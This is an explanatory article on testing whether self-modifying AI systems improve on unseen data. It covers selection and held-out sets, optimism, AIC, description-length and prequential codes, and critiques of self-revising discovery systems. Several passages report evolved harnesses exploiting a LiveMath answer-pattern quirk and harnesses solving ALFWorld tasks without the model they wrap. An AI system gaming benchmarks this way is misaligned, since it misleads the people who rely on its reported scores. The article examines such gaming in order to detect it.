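# Testing whether self-modifying AI systems improve on unseen data

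## What does it mean for a self-modifying system to improve?

A self-modifying AI system changes parts of itself, such as its written instructions, its program code or the weights of its neural network, and keeps the changes that raise its score on some set of tasks. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would raise its expected reward. Such proofs are not practical for systems that run on large language models (neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text), so developers use tests instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that edits its own code. Each new version then runs on coding benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a way of marking the answers.

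A test is much weaker than a proof. A system can do better on the fifty tasks in a test but no better, or worse, on every other task of the same kind. Its test score would be the same if it had improved on those other tasks too.

In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as the weights of a language model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. They use "self-improvement" only for changes to the weights or scaffold that last beyond the current task. An assistant that collects facts during a conversation and loses them when it ends has adapted temporarily, but it has not modified itself in this sense because it starts the next conversation as the same system.

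### One turn of the loop

In a self-modification loop, a system repeatedly proposes a change to itself, scores it, and keeps or rejects it. Prompt rewriting is the easiest case to follow because only a few lines of English change. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran such loops on TREC, a collection of questions each labeled with one of 50 answer types, such as HUM:ind for a particular person or NUM:date for a date. A small language model predicts the label. The loop leaves the model's weights fixed and changes only the instruction that precedes every question, which starts as "Classify the question."

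The turn begins with the proposer, the part of the loop that generates candidates. Here, the proposer is the same language model in a different role. It receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four questions that the model got wrong, each with the wrong answer and the right one. It is told to write a better instruction in under 120 words, one that helps "in general (not only on these examples)". It writes four candidate instructions.

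Next, the four candidates and the incumbent (the current version) all label the same n questions, called the selection set. In the main experiments, n was 16, 64 or 256. The scorer, a short piece of code, assigns scores by comparing the model's output with the correct label.

An acceptance rule then decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. The greedy rule installs the best-scoring candidate if it beats the incumbent by any margin; otherwise the incumbent stays. The proposer then gets four new failures and the cycle repeats. These experiments run for twenty rounds and use the same selection set each time.

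One of these loops, with a newer model, ended on an instruction of about 80 words. It sorts questions into entities, people and attributes, with rules for each, and calls for only the label as output. Two of the rules assign questions about nicknames to different labels. Some lines presumably help with questions the model hasn't seen, while others may fit only the questions that happened to come up, and nobody could tell which are which by reading them.

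### What the systems change

Prompts and code are the most common targets, because changing them takes few resources and is easy to undo. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt optimiser that keeps a pool of candidates, whereas Hu and Tang's loop keeps one incumbent. A language model studies the record of a failed attempt, including details such as compiler error messages, and rewrites the prompt. The new version must beat its parent on a handful of tasks before it enters the pool and goes through the full selection set. Other systems keep the model fixed and rewrite everything around it at once, including the prompts, tools, memory and the code that connects them. Many researchers call these parts together the harness.

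Changing a model's weights takes longer and costs more than changing its scaffold. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model read a passage, list its implications, and train on that list. The updated model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy served as the list's score. This process selects recipes for updating the model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines such a "self-edit" broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system intends to improve its future performance on a task. Such a procedure could change the weights, the scaffold or both, so the division between the two groups reflects current practice.

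A system can also revise a scientific theory and the vocabulary used to state it, for example by adding a concept or dropping a law. Ren and colleagues trace this line of work back to two early programs by Douglas Lenat: AM, which proposed and extended mathematical concepts, and EURISKO, which rewrote its own rules of thumb. EURISKO's user did much of the scoring, by interpreting the output and pruning unproductive rules by hand.

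### Population performance

What all these systems are after, at least on paper, is a better score on tasks in general. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, give the definition in a form that covers prompts, code, tools and weights alike. Let Q be the distribution of tasks that matter, let W be a task drawn at random from Q, and let s(A, W) be the score of system A on that task, between 0 and 1. The population performance of A is then

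V(A) = E[s(A, W)],

the expected score on a fresh task. For the question classifier, V(A) is simply the probability that it labels the next question correctly. If the model's answers vary from one run to the next, the expectation averages over that variation too.

Suppose now that a candidate B might replace the incumbent A. B is a genuine improvement if V(B) − V(A) is above zero. Accepting a candidate for which the difference is zero or negative is a false acceptance. (Sun and colleagues also allow a stricter standard, on which the difference has to exceed some margin that makes the change worth having.)

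Nobody can observe V. What a loop can do is draw n tasks, run both versions on each, and average the differences:

(1/n) × the sum over i of [s(B, Wᵢ) − s(A, Wᵢ)].

With right-or-wrong scoring, only tasks that one version gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the estimated gain. Suppose that, on 16 questions, the candidate gets three right that the incumbent got wrong, and one wrong that the incumbent got right. The estimated gain is 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points. Its standard error is the square root of v/n, where n is the number of questions and v is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the gain, here about 0.23. The standard error is therefore about 12 points, roughly as large as the gain. With 600 questions and the same rate of disagreement, it would be about 2 points.

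The estimate is right on average only if the n tasks are a fresh sample that had no part in producing B. Agrawal and colleagues state their goal as the highest expected score over a task distribution, within a budget of runs. Their algorithm returns the candidate with the highest average on the same fixed set of items it used to compare candidates during the search. This is a sensible way to pursue the goal, but the winning average is not an estimate of V in the sense just given.

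V also depends on Q. An instruction that improves the labelling of TREC questions may not help with questions that people type into a bank's help page, and a system can improve on one distribution while getting worse on another. A claim that a system has improved therefore can't be checked unless it names the distribution.

### Four bodies of evidence

The items on which somebody runs a self-modifying system fall into four groups.

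- Training data are the items from which the proposals come, whether the system fits its weights to them or, like the four failed questions above, they go into the proposer's prompt.
- The selection set contains the items whose scores decide which candidates survive.
- The held-out set contains items that influenced neither the proposals nor the choices among them.
- Data from a different distribution come from some other process altogether, such as another benchmark, another year or actual use.

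Sun and colleagues' experiment separates the first three. A language model proposed changes to a program that predicts the type of forest cover on a plot of land. The researchers used 50,000 examples to fit each candidate program and 20,000 more for feedback, which together are training data. They used another 2,000 or 10,000 examples, depending on the run, to decide which changes to keep. They withheld a final 50,000 from every method and used them only to measure how each accepted change affected the program's performance.

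Held-out items normally come from the same source as the selection set, so a system can score well on them by exploiting a quirk of that source. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found a case of this in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions that guided the search, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven, and that option was always the right answer. Three harness-evolving systems exploited this pattern, which also worked on the held-out questions because they share it. With one evolved harness, a very small model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained such an option, but only 22 of the 71 that did not. This is an improvement on the distribution of LiveMath questions, by the definition above, but it is worth very little as a gain in mathematics.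 Questions from another source are needed to detect the difference.

An item's group depends on what the item has influenced, not on the name of the file or code variable that holds it. For example, GEPA takes a single data set called "training" data and splits it into one part that supplies feedback for the rewrites and another that is used to pick the winner. That data set therefore contains both training data and a selection set.

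The word "held-out" can mislead in the same way. In a second experiment, Zweiger and colleagues had their model solve grid puzzles, each with a few worked examples and one "held-out" test input. The model chose how to train itself on the worked examples, then attempted the test input, and choices that led to the right answer were reinforced. The test input was held out from the weight update on the worked examples, but it was training data for learning to make better choices, because it supplied the reward. Zweiger and colleagues measured the result on eight other puzzles, which were held out from both kinds of learning, though they had picked these beforehand as ones the base model could solve with a good training recipe.

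An item can even hold two roles at once. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, the four failures came from the selection set, so the same questions were used to inspire the rewrites and then to judge them. For the main study, they drew the failures from a separate pool of 256 questions. They also used identifiers to keep 600 held-out questions separate, but a later audit found 12 question texts that appeared on both sides of the split under different identifiers. The overlap affected at most two held-out questions in any one run, and dropping all 12 did not change the conclusions.

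Held-out data can also influence the system through people. If a developer dislikes the held-out score, adjusts the loop and runs it again, they have used the held-out set for selection, and from then on it is a selection set even if it is still called held-out.

### What else can raise a score

A higher score can have explanations other than real improvement, and the simplest is chance. A rewrite that has no effect on V still changes some answers, and on 16 questions those changes will often raise the score. Repeated selection makes this worse, because a loop that picks the best of four candidates in each of twenty rounds has eighty chances at a lucky score. After the first round, earlier results on the same questions have also helped shape the candidates. Testing on a fresh held-out set exposes both lucky scores and gains that are specific to the reused questions.

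It does not expose the rest. The new version may spend more compute per task, for example by trying five times and keeping the best attempt. Its V may then really be higher, since s(A, W) has no term for compute, but the gain did not require a redesign. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that plain repeated sampling did better on average than evolving the harness with the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

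The scorer may be faulty, or may have changed between two measurements. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of those 89 tasks for version 2.1, including some whose instructions did not match their tests, so an unchanged agent could score differently on the old and new versions. If the scorer is faulty, V is the average of the wrong quantity, and adding items only makes the estimate of that quantity more precise.

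Finally, the base model may have been trained on the test items before the loop started. Zhang and colleagues think it likely that SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, is in the training data of the models tested on it. Sun and colleagues' guarantees assume that the evaluation items are independent of the starting system. Training on the benchmark breaks that assumption, even if the loop keeps its files separate. Knowledge of the benchmark can also come from the proposer, the model that writes the changes. Ding and colleagues had a strong model write harnesses for much weaker ones on ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, and some of these harnesses solved the search tasks without calling the weaker model. The evolved harnesses did nearly as well on test games that included kinds of task absent from the search, and Ding and colleagues suspect that the strong model already knew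 the benchmark.

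## What do AIC and description length measure?

A system can't learn from the items in a held-out set, so statisticians have long tried to judge a model on the same data they fitted it to. They measure the fit and then correct for the advantage the model gets from having been fitted to that data. A statistic of this kind is called an in-sample criterion. The two best known are Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each fitted parameter, and description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a model and then state the data using that model. Lower is better for both. Neither needs held-out items, but each can be evidence about new data if certain things were settled before the data came in.

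### Optimism

*How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) starts with a professional football player's record of 100 field goal attempts between 1969 and 1972. Efron fitted a two-parameter curve giving the chance of success at each distance, and predicted a success wherever that chance was above one half. The rule was wrong about 31 of the 100 kicks. It would probably do worse on the next 100, because Efron had fitted the curve to the same kicks he used to check it.

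The optimism of a fitted model is its error on new data minus its error on the data used to fit it. Efron estimated it at 1.2 percentage points for the kicker. When he fitted the same kind of curve to only 20 of the kicks, it misclassified 8 of them, and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points, because two parameters can fit the chance variation in 20 kicks much more closely than in 100.

For a model that predicts a number, the size of the optimism takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that each observation yᵢ is a true value μᵢ plus noise, and that the noise has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent from one observation to the next. The model turns the n observations into n fitted values mᵢ. Now imagine measuring everything again at the same inputs, with fresh noise, to get new observations yᵢ*. Expanding the two squared errors around μᵢ gives

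E(yᵢ − mᵢ)² = σ² + E(mᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2 cov(mᵢ, yᵢ)

E(yᵢ* − mᵢ)² = σ² + E(mᵢ − μᵢ)².

The covariance in the first line measures how far a fitted value and its own observation move together. It is missing from the second line because the fitted value can't have responded to noise that had not yet occurred. Subtracting the first line from the second and averaging over the n points leaves

optimism = (2/n) × the sum over i of cov(mᵢ, yᵢ).

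Optimism is therefore large when each observation has a strong pull on its own prediction. In a linear model fitted by least squares, raising yᵢ by one unit raises mᵢ by some fixed fraction hᵢ of a unit, so the covariance is hᵢσ². If the model is nothing more than the average of the observations, every hᵢ is 1/n and they add up to 1. With p coefficients they add up to p. Hence

optimism = 2pσ²/n.

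We can check the formula in the extreme case where there are as many coefficients as points. The fitted curve then passes through every observation, and the training error is zero. The formula correctly gives an error of 2σ² on new data, with σ² from the old noise that the curve has copied and σ² from the new noise.

*Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), a later survey of the same theory, shows in its simplest example that the corrected estimate can differ noticeably from the true error in a single experiment. A fourth-degree polynomial, which has five coefficients, is fitted to 20 simulated points with noise of variance 2. The formula gives an optimism of 2 × 5 × 2/20, or 1. The training error was 1.99, so the corrected estimate is 2.99, but the true error, computed from the simulation, was 2.40. The formula gives the average optimism over many repetitions of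 the experiment, and in this repetition the training error happened to be well above its average of 1.5.

A penalty computed from p, σ² and n is the same whether the training error happens to fall far below the true error or close to it. Estimating the penalty from the data doesn't fix this. Efron simulated 100 data sets of 20 observations each, where the true error averaged 34.2% and the training error 25.4%. His estimate of the optimism, the gap between the two errors, was nearly right on average. But its correlation with the actual optimism was −0.84, so it tended to be lowest for the data sets where the gap was largest.

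The covariance formula is far more general than the count of coefficients because it holds for any procedure that turns observations into predictions. If the procedure includes a search through many models, the search adds to the covariance. Nobody observes the covariance directly, but one can estimate it by generating artificial data from the fitted model, rerunning the whole procedure on each artificial data set, and measuring how much the predictions change with the observations. *Resampling Plans* does this for a logistic regression with 17 parameters and 200 transplant patients. Going by the parameter count, the covariances should add up to about 17, but their sum averaged 23 over 100 simulations. The simple count therefore missed about a quarter of the penalty, even in a standard model of modest size.

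### How AIC corrects for it

Squared error is only one way to score a prediction. Many models give probabilities, and for these the natural measure of fit is the likelihood, the probability that the model assigned to the data that actually came up. Maximum likelihood fitting picks the parameter values that make this probability as large as possible. Akaike (1973), in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, showed that one can regard this method as the approximate optimisation of an information-theoretic quantity, and drew from this a way to choose between models as well as to fit one. His criterion is

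AIC = −2 ln(maximised likelihood) + 2p,

where p is the number of fitted parameters.

The 2p term in AIC corrects for the same optimism, measured in log-likelihood. Suppose the model is correct for some true parameter values. On the data used for fitting, the fitted values give a log-likelihood that is p/2 higher on average than the true values give, because the fitting procedure chose them to maximize it. On a new data set of the same size, the fitted values give a log-likelihood that is p/2 lower on average than the true values give. The log-likelihood on the fitting data therefore overstates performance on new data by p on average. AIC multiplies the log-likelihood by −2, so the penalty is 2p. An additional parameter lowers AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1, which means multiplying the likelihood by more than about 2.7. For linear regression with known noise variance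 σ², choosing the lowest AIC is equivalent to choosing the lowest training error plus 2pσ²/n.

AIC divided by 2n thus estimates the expected log loss on a new item, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Expected log loss is a kind of population performance, but it differs from the share of correct answers, because a model can improve its log loss by becoming less confident in its mistakes without getting more items right. A system that outputs only an answer, like the question classifier whose instruction Hu and Tang's loop rewrote, has no AIC until someone assigns probabilities to its answers and decides what counts as a fitted parameter. Counting parameters makes little sense for an instruction in English.

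### The link to cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model to all but one item, scores its prediction for the missing item, and repeats this for every item. It therefore amounts to n very small held-out tests. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, found that when the score is the logarithm of the predicted probability and n is large, the total is approximately the maximised log-likelihood minus p, the number of fitted parameters. This is AIC divided by −2, so the two methods then choose the same model.

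His argument starts by removing one item, which shifts the fitted parameters slightly. The shift is proportional to the item's pull on the parameters and inversely proportional to the curvature of the log-likelihood, since the estimates move less when the peak is sharply curved. The shift lowers the probability of the removed item by an amount that depends on the same pull. Adding up these losses over all items gives a sum with one term for each parameter. If the model is correct, the average squared pull equals the average curvature, a standard identity in likelihood theory, so every term equals 1 and the sum is p.

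Stone says his key assumption is that the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the correction still lowers the score but need not equal p, and he notes that one can say little more about it without further assumptions. Cross-validation doesn't need this assumption, because it refits the model instead of predicting the effect of refitting, but its estimates are noisier. In the polynomial example, it estimated an error of 3.59 when the true error was 2.40, and one of the 20 points contributed 40% of that estimate.

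The two methods also estimate error on different kinds of new data. The derivation of optimism above kept the inputs and drew new noise, as if the kicker would attempt the same 100 distances again. Cross-validation scores each item at an input not used in the fit, where prediction is usually harder. For linear regression with normally distributed data, *Resampling Plans* reports that the factor 2 in the penalty should become 2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to allow for new inputs. With five coefficients this is 2.43 for 20 points and 2.01 for 1,000, so the difference shrinks as the data grow. A self-modification loop is meant to improve performance on new tasks, so the version with new inputs is the relevant one.

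Even a correct AIC is only modestly reliable for choosing between two models. If one model is correct and another adds a single unnecessary parameter, Stone's result implies that the larger model has the lower AIC whenever a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 2. This happens about 16% of the time, however much data there is. It does little harm when there is a lot of data, because the extra parameter then hardly affects the predictions. But one shouldn't take a slightly lower AIC as a sign that the extra parameter is real.

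### Two-part codes

Description length instead measures how briefly the data can be written down. A code is a scheme for writing messages in bits, and codes and probabilities are interchangeable. Any set of probabilities has a code that uses about −log₂ q bits for an outcome of probability q, so an outcome of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. A model therefore compresses the data well if it gives high probability to what happens.

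Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978 with the two-part code (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). The first part of the message encodes the model, including its parameter values, and the second encodes the data using the model's probabilities. The preferred model is the one that gives the shortest total message.

Two models can describe 1,000 tosses of a coin. The fair-coin model has no parameter to state and needs exactly 1,000 bits for the data. The other model has an adjustable probability of heads. If 700 of the tosses were heads, setting that probability to 0.7 reduces the data to 881 bits. Stating the 0.7 takes about 5 bits, so the total is 886, well below 1,000. If 520 were heads, a probability of 0.52 saves just over 1 bit on the data but still takes about 5 to state, so the fair-coin model gives the shorter description.

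The 5 bits specify the probability as precisely as the data justify. A thousand tosses (n = 1,000) determine it only to within roughly 1/√n, so a grid of about √n values is fine enough, and specifying one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits. A regular model with k parameters therefore needs about (k/2) log₂ n bits in addition to those for the data. Doubling this and converting to natural logarithms gives k ln n, the penalty that the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses in place of AIC's 2k. When the choice is among a fixed, finite list of models, AIC tends to pick the one that predicts best, whereas BIC settles on the smallest model that contains the truth as n grows. Grünwald and Roos report a proof that no method fully achieves both.

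Later versions of the theory avoid the awkward step of stating parameters on a grid. One of them measures a model's complexity by how many different data sets it could have fitted. It takes the highest probability that the model can give to each possible data set by adjusting its parameters, and adds up these probabilities. For two tosses of the adjustable coin, the sequences with two heads or two tails can each reach a probability of 1, and the two mixed sequences can reach 1/4 each, so the sum is 2.5. Its logarithm, about 1.3 bits, is the complexity that Grünwald and Roos add to the number of bits needed to encode the data under the best fit. For a model with nothing to adjust, the sum is 1 and the complexity is zero. A model flexible enough to fit every sequence of n tosses perfectly has a sum of 2ⁿ and a complexity of n bits, which cancels the n bits saved by its perfect fit.

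Description length guards against overfitting in the sense that a code that does well on some data sets must do badly on others, because the probabilities it gives to all possible data sets can't add up to more than 1. A plain measure of fit has no such limit, since enlarging a model can't worsen its best fit.

### Prequential codes

A second way to describe the data leaves out any description of the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain it as a message from Alice to Bob. They have identical copies of an untrained model and have agreed on how to train it. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She encodes the first label using the model's predictions, and Bob decodes it using the same predictions. Both then train their copies on that item, which keeps the copies identical, and move on to the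 second label. At the end Bob has all the labels and a trained model, although Alice never sent him the weights, which for a large language model might have taken billions of bits.

The length of the whole message in bits is the sum of −log₂ qᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability that the model gave to label i just before training on it. This encoding is called the prequential code, from "predictive" and "sequential". Suppose the learner sets the probability of heads to (number of heads so far + ½)/(number of tosses so far + 1), and the tosses are heads, heads, tails, heads. It gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 1/6 and 5/8, which take 1.0, 0.4, 2.6 and 0.7 bits, or 4.7 in total. Someone who knew the outcome in advance and set the probability of heads to 3/4 throughout would have needed only 3.2 bits. The learner needs more because it has to estimate the probability as it goes, but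 the difference grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses.

This closely resembles a held-out test, because item i has not influenced the model that predicts it. If the items are independent draws from one source, the expected code length of item i equals the current model's expected log loss on a fresh item. Grünwald and Roos distinguish this from cross-validation by its direction, since the analyst tests forward, on the next item, whereas cross-validation leaves out each item in turn. They also point out that the same reading applies to codes not built this way, because any probability distribution over whole data sets breaks down into a series of predictions, each conditional on the items before it. The code lengths of those predictions add up to the length of the description.

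The prequential total adds up the losses of n successive models, the early ones trained on almost no data, so it doesn't measure the performance of the finished model. Donoway and colleagues subtract n times the final model's loss on separate test data from this total, and interpret the remainder as the predictive information that training has put into the weights. When the labels are random, there is nothing to learn and the remainder is near zero. If training doesn't make the model worse on new data, the prequential total per item on average overestimates the final model's loss, which is safer than underestimating it.

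The protection also applies only the first time the program sees each item. Most training runs go through the data several times, and from the second pass on, the loss is ordinary training error. The program can train on batches, as is usual in practice, as long as it scores every item in a batch before the update. The method does not require counting parameters, so it suits neural networks, where Donoway and colleagues consider it unclear how the number of parameters relates to effective complexity.

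### A guarantee for short descriptions

AIC and the prequential code both give estimates that are right on average, or nearly so. For rules that are simply right or wrong on each item, description length also supports a guarantee. Fix a code for all the rules that a search might ever produce, and fix it before drawing the n items. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every rule in the code satisfies

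true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n),

where L is the length of that rule's description in bits.

The proof starts with a single rule chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the rule's true error exceeds its training error by more than e is at most exp(−2ne²). The proof then divides the permitted failure probability d among the rules, giving a rule of length L the share d × 2⁻ᴸ. The shares add up to at most d because the values of 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1 in any code whose messages can be told apart without markers between them. Setting exp(−2ne²) equal to d × 2⁻ᴸ and solving for e gives the square root in the bound.

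With n = 10,000 and d = 0.05, the margin is about 6 percentage points for a 100-bit description and about 19 points for a 1,000-bit one. For a single rule named in advance, L is zero and the margin is 1.2 points.

Each word of a prompt takes 12 bits if it comes from a fixed vocabulary of 4,096 words, so an 80-word instruction, like the one Hu and Tang's loop arrived at, takes a little under 1,000 bits. The language model that reads the instruction adds nothing to L, provided its weights were fixed before anyone drew the items. Reducing the margin for such an instruction to 5 points would require about 134,000 labelled questions. With 256 questions, the largest selection set in the main experiments, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. The same 256 questions would give a margin of less than 8 points if they were used as a fresh held-out set for one finished instruction.

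In exchange for this weakness, the guarantee covers all the rules in the code at once, so it holds regardless of how the search found the winning rule, how many candidates it tried, or how often it used the same 10,000 items.

*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) attributes the generalisation of rules with short descriptions to how few such rules there are, rather than to their simplicity. There are very few short strings, so anyone who finds a rule with a short description has searched a small space. The paper illustrates this by numbering all possible rules and admitting only those whose number is m raised to the power mᵐ, where m is a prime no larger than n, the number of items to classify. Most of these rules are enormously long programs, but there are only about n/ln n of them. The probability that any of them classifies all n items correctly despite a true error rate of q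 or more is at most n(1 − q)ⁿ/ln n. For 1,000 items and an error rate of 1%, this is below 1%. An equally small set of short rules would get the same guarantee. Description length L therefore matters because it limits the number of alternatives, and a rule gets no better guarantee from being short in some other language.

### When the criteria are evidence about new data

AIC's penalty corrects for fitting p numbers inside a given model, and for nothing else. Suppose that an analyst has 100 possible predictors and reports the best model that uses five of them. The penalty for the five coefficients is 10, whether the analyst named those five beforehand or picked them from the 75 million possible sets of five. A lower AIC is therefore evidence of a lower log loss on new items when all of the following hold:

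- The analyst listed a small number of models before seeing the data.
- Each likelihood is regular, which means roughly that it is smooth and has a single peak away from the edge of the permitted values. Neural networks generally fail this condition, because many different settings of the weights produce the same predictions.
- The models are at least close to correct, and n is large compared with p.
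- The items are independent, and the new ones come from the same source.

A two-part code can account for the larger search. Grünwald and Roos first encode how many of the predictors are in use and then which ones. For five out of 100 this takes about 33 bits, or roughly 45 on AIC's scale, in addition to the bits for the coefficients. But this penalty is fair only if the analyst chose the code before seeing the data. An analyst who has already seen the data can design a code that identifies the winning model with a single bit. Similarly, for a prequential total, the learner's starting point, its training method and the order of the items must not depend on labels it has yet to predict.

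Suppose the incumbent is a single, fully specified set of probabilities, and the rival is any code chosen in advance, including a prequential one that learns as it goes. If the incumbent's probabilities are correct, the chance that the rival describes the data in at least K fewer bits is at most 2⁻ᴷ, for any amount of data. A saving of 10 bits would then occur less than once in a thousand times, so it is strong evidence that the incumbent's probabilities are wrong. It does not by itself show that the rival will predict the next item better, since both may be wrong. The bound no longer applies if the system rewrites the rival, or the language in which it counts the bits, after seeing which version wins.

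## Why does a better AIC or a shorter description not show that a self-revising system generalises?

Wang and Buehler (2026), in *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, present two systems that rewrite the terms they use to describe their data. One accepts a revised theory if it shortens the total description of the data, and the other accepts a model if it lowers AIC. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, object that such a criterion depends only on the revised system and the data used to fit it. A system could therefore improve its score while gaining almost nothing on other data.

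Wang and Buehler distinguish search, which looks for a better theory in a fixed vocabulary, from discovery, which changes the vocabulary. A discovery might add a new kind of quantity or a new operation for combining quantities. Much of their article uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, to define how old results carry over to a new vocabulary, but the rules for accepting a change are much simpler.

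### A theory of protein flexibility

The first system, Builder/Breaker, predicts which parts of a protein are flexible. Its target is the B-factor, which crystallographers report for each atom and which is larger when the atom's position is more spread out in the crystal. The system uses one atom from each residue (one link in the protein chain) and rescales the B-factors within each chain. Its inputs come from a standard mechanical model that puts a spring between any two residues less than 10 ångströms apart. The model gives each residue's compliance, which is how soft the structure is around it, and how much the residue takes part in the chain's slowest collective motion.

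Two agents, both running on the language model GPT-5.5, do the work. The Breaker picks proteins that are likely to expose a failure of the current theory. The Builder proposes edits to the formula, such as adding a term or swapping one quantity for another. The system then refits the incumbent and the candidate to all the data collected so far, including the new proteins. It accepts the candidate if

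bits to state the formula + bits to state the data using the formula

comes to less than the same total for the incumbent.

The run had four stages. R² in the table is the share of the variation in B-factors that the theory accounts for.

| Stage | Residues in the data | R² on those residues | Change in formula length (bits) | Gain over the previous theory (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 0.48 | – | – |
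| 1 | 263 | 0.68 | +39.1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 691 | 0.54 | −14.4 | 37.3 |
| 3 | 1,171 | 0.41 | −10.3 | 54.3 |

The final theory predicts a rescaled B-factor of

−0.133 + 0.224 × c × (m + 2.268),

where c is the logarithm of the residue's compliance and m is its part in the slowest motion, both rescaled within the chain. If the bracket is negative, it counts as zero. The formula therefore predicts the most flexibility for residues that are both soft and active in the collective motion.

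In Wang and Buehler's article, the data grew 9.6 times between the first and last stages, while the formula grew only 1.3 times, from 44 to 59 bits. This doesn't show that the theory came to explain ten times as much, because anyone can refit a formula of fixed length to any amount of data. How much it explains depends on how well it fits, and R² fell from 0.48 to 0.41. Wang and Buehler warn against reading that as a decline, because each value comes from its own stage's data, later stages include harder proteins, and the stages share no held-out set. For the same reasons, the growth in data doesn't show that the theory applies more widely.

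The theory does compress its data. If errors are normally distributed, an R² of 0.41 on 1,171 residues saves about 446 bits compared with predicting the average for every residue, and the formula takes 59 bits to encode. At stage 0, the saving was about 58 bits and the formula took 44. But the saving per residue fell from 0.47 bits at stage 0 to 0.38.

The DAIR.AI Academy website's summary of the article, *Self-Revising Discovery Systems*, says the description-length rule separates real structural gains from added complexity. It calls the rule deliberately strict because it accepted only 25 of 388 proposals. These counts match the article, but a low acceptance rate can equally come from a Builder that makes many poor proposals.

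### A network of fibres

The second system, CategoryScienceClaw, keeps a record of every model it compares, including the ones it rejects. In the article's main example, it analyses a network of 12 fibres together with a table of stress against strain. One model describes the network by its number of fibres. The other uses the direction in which most of the fibres point and a stiffness, which comes from fitting the line

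stress = stiffness × strain + constant.

The line has an R² of 0.999989. The second model's AIC is 123.9 lower and it passes some diagnostic checks, so the system accepts it.

It's unclear what the AIC difference of 124 is evidence for, though a difference that large would usually be decisive. The whole network has one fibre count, so the count can't explain why stress changes from one row of the table to the next. The fitted line doesn't include fibre direction either. With an R² this high, a straight line would beat a constant by about 124 on AIC if the table had 11 rows. The difference may therefore reflect only that the material resists stretching. Wang and Buehler present the case as a demonstration of auditable record-keeping on computed inputs and say it isn't an empirical validation.

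### The objection

Chen and colleagues came to the question from RNA design. Their own program solved 43 of 60 targets according to the folding predictor it was optimising against, but only one according to three predictors together. They argue that no statistic computed from a system and its own scorer, including a compression gate, could have revealed that gap. They also point out that Wang and Buehler report no control for the amount of computation. They describe these points as a difference in the evidence reported, and they grant that a theory of changing vocabularies has a different purpose from an audit.

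The objection describes the two acceptance rules correctly, but it doesn't show that such rules provide no information about new data. The guarantee for short descriptions also uses only a rule and the data behind it, yet it limits the rule's error on new items because somebody fixed the code before drawing the data. Whether the objection holds for a self-revising system therefore depends on what the system leaves fixed. It might change the set of candidates, the language, the data or the scorer.

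### A search that nobody pays for

Suppose an analyst has 100 observations of pure noise with a known variance σ². A system has 1,000 possible predictors, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. The predictors are independent of each other and of the noise, so none has any predictive value. The system tries them one at a time and proposes the one that fits best.

A predictor's z-score is its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error. By chance alone, about one z-score in a thousand is beyond 3.3 in either direction, so the best of these predictors will typically have a z-score of about that size. Fitting it lowers the sum of squared errors by z²σ², or 10.9σ². With 100 observations, the training error falls by about 11% of the noise variance. Minus twice the log-likelihood falls by 10.9 and the penalty for one more coefficient is 2, so AIC falls by about 9 and the system accepts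 the predictor.

The fitted coefficient is 3.3σ/√100, or 0.33σ, when it should be zero. This raises the expected squared error on new data by 0.33²σ², again about 11% of the noise variance. The training error therefore understates the held-out error by about 22% of the noise variance, while the formula based on the parameter count gives a difference of 2%.

BIC's penalty is heavier, at ln 100 ≈ 4.6, but still well below 10.9. A low acceptance rate doesn't prevent false acceptances either. The system accepted only one predictor in a thousand, which is far stricter than 25 in 388, and that one was false.

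The system gets the right answer if its code also counts the bits needed to identify the chosen predictor. The better fit saves 7.9 bits on the data, but naming one predictor out of 1,000 takes 10 bits and stating its coefficient takes about 3.3 more. The whole description therefore gets about 5 bits longer, and the system rejects the change. If we repeated the experiment many times with fresh noise, the best predictor would shorten the whole description only about 2% of the time.

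In 1998 Jianming Ye proposed a more general way to account for a search, called *generalised degrees of freedom*. It replaces the number of parameters with a measure of how sensitive the fitted values are to the data. To calculate it, one changes an observation slightly, reruns the whole procedure, including the choice of predictor, and measures how much that observation's own fitted value changes. The generalised degrees of freedom are the sum of these responses over all the observations, averaged over repetitions. This total equals the sum of covariances that determines optimism, divided by σ².

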